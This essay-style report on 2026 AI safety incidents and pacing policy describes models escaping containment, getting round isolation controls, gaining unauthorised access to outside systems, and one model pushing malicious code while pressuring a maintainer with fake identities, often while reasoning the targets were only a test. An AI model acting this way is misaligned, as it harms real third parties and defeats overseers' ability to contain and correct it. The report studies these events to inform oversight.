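Suppose, as an invented case, that a company has a 12-month margin, tests every 3 months and needs 8 months to prepare a safeguard. The minimum lead time is 9 months, which is enough. If AI progress then doubles in speed, the margin shrinks to 6 months and the minimum lead time to 3, so the safeguard could be 5 months late even though the company has kept its promise. The concern is not only theoretical, because METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before.

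A company can compensate by lowering the threshold, testing more often or preparing the safeguard before any model needs it. Preparing early is the most reliable of these, but it takes money and staff time that would be wasted if the ability never appeared. It also makes a conditional commitment less attractive to sceptics.

On September 1, 2026, Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had already warned that Astra might reach this level, so its staff had some time to prepare. The company announced stronger safeguards for the release.

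The test detected the ability, which is encouraging, but it measured what the model could do if someone directed it to attack. In several of the year's most worrying incidents, models did things nobody had asked them to do. Developers need separate tests for that behaviour, and those tests are harder to design because the behaviour may be rare.

### The July test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found one such case by accident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models in July 2026. The models had to find protected data in a simulated network. To find out what they could do, AISI gave them access to the internet and switched off some of their developers' safeguards.

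In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

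The behaviour began on July 25 but went unnoticed for up to three days, until an alert about unusual network traffic reached AISI's security team on the morning of July 28. Staff stopped every run within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching this exercise as it ran.

AISI has tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing live monitoring. It also started checking that each task has a legitimate solution, because in some runs a mistake in the instructions had made the task appear impossible to the model within the rules. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". A conditional commitment to review the decision whenever models passed a certain level of capability might have prevented the incident.

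Whether the incident was a good warning depends partly on what the model believed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in simulations for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

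Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because if testers excused every attack by a model that thought it was in a test, they would discard most of the warnings that testing can produce.

Some people dismissed the warning anyway. Out-Law reports that commentators wondered whether such incidents were a publicity stunt to show off how powerful the companies' models were. The unusual conditions also gave sceptics grounds for doubt, which is roughly what Yudkowsky meant by smoke that people can argue about.

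### A warning nobody read

Anthropic missed an earlier warning for months. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

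Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. In August it discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

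At least six months therefore passed between the January incident and its discovery. State laws that require a company to report some incidents within days would not have helped, because nobody at Anthropic knew there was anything to report. The delay also supports Casper and colleagues' view that evidence does not accumulate on its own while governments wait, since Anthropic already had the transcript but had to search for it.

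### OpenAI's two pauses

Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on August 18 that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment it was running in.

On September 20, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that day. The company had also disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without permission (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026).

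During the pause, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had become more persistent at completing tasks, but the head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally, this documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make its safety cases as rigorous as those.

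On October 23, OpenAI announced that it had resumed reinforcement learning training and internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes made by November: frontier training has no live internet access, the company's strongest models continually look for weaknesses in the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

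These changes are substantial, and they show that a company can give up some speed when it has good reason to worry. But the lessons of one warning shot were not enough to prevent another incident. The September escape came 33 days after OpenAI announced its August pause. A stop mechanism also failed when somebody needed it, which shows that a safeguard can exist on paper without being ready to use.

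### The employees' letter

On July 28, the day of AISI's alert, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers worried about how quickly AI was taking over AI research, a gradual change with no single moment that would prompt an alert.

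Company leaders responded in September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* about six weeks after the letter. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and called on other companies and governments to help slow the pace.

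Amodei said he changed his mind because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer and because a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems they had not been asked to attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents got round the controls meant to isolate them during security tests, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei noted that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

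This is the best evidence from 2026 for the hope that small accidents prompt action. A minor incident at one company helped persuade Amodei, the head of a competitor, to accept new obligations. But he had worked on AI safety for a decade, so he was easier to persuade than most people. The effects of the letter, the incidents and the resignations of that autumn are also hard to separate.

Government action has been slower and mostly voluntary. The White House Accord of September 29 encouraged outside evaluation, and Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei wanted a federal law to limit the pace of AI research, but four months after the letter it was still only an outline in an essay.

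### A wait of 60 to 90 days

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a dangerous model. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could lengthen substantially.

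Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. It has also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

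In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) supports most of the proposals but thinks the wait is too short. According to the AI Futures Project's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week delay to training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

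The effect is small because a company can keep doing research with its previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and got similar results, estimating that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down could gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research. The two estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that the group's figures are very uncertain.

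The mathematician Olle Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from an AI that nobody can stop. On the generous assumption that all progress stops during each wait, six 14-day waits would gain people 84 days, and six 60-day waits would gain 360 days, close to the lower end of what Amodei wants. The benefit of a wait therefore depends heavily on what the company may do during it, as well as on its length.

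Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, and objects that it will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international agreement, because it expects making superintelligence safe to take many years. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example also encourages other companies to race. Amodei replies to such views that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian governments must not build advanced AI first and a pause would deprive people of its benefits.

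These critics mostly judge the wait by how much it delays AI. The wait would also give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one, and its length determines how much of that study they could finish. AISI stopped the July test in an hour and published its first report in a week, but its study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did appeared on October 23, 87 days after the alert. A 90-day wait would just have covered that investigation, a 60-day wait would not, and Anthropic's 14 days would have ended while it was still in its early stages. Even a 90-day wait would have ended long before anyone noticed the January incident.

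The table compares the wait with some other preparation times.

| Task | Time taken | Equivalent in 90-day waits |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's study of Mythos 5's behaviour | 87 days | 1 |
| Illinois audits, from signing the law to the first requirement | About 17 months | About 6 |
| California's new rules for driverless cars, from first draft to completion | 20 months | About 7 |
| Learning from human comparisons, from the 2017 research to ChatGPT | About 5 years | About 20 |
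| EU rules for high-risk AI, from proposal to first duties | Over 6.5 years | About 27 |

Some research now goes much faster. The copies of Claude in Anthropic's April experiment took five days, so a company could run many such experiments in 60 days, although people would still have to check the results.

Governments can also act within days if they already have the power to do so, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's models in June, but creating a new power takes longer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also criticizes political institutions for being slow, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

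An agency would need legal authority to extend Amodei's waiting period before it could use the first few months to decide whether people needed more time. In September, he estimated that AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet sometime between March and September 2027. California took about a year to go from vetoing one AI safety bill to signing a weaker one.
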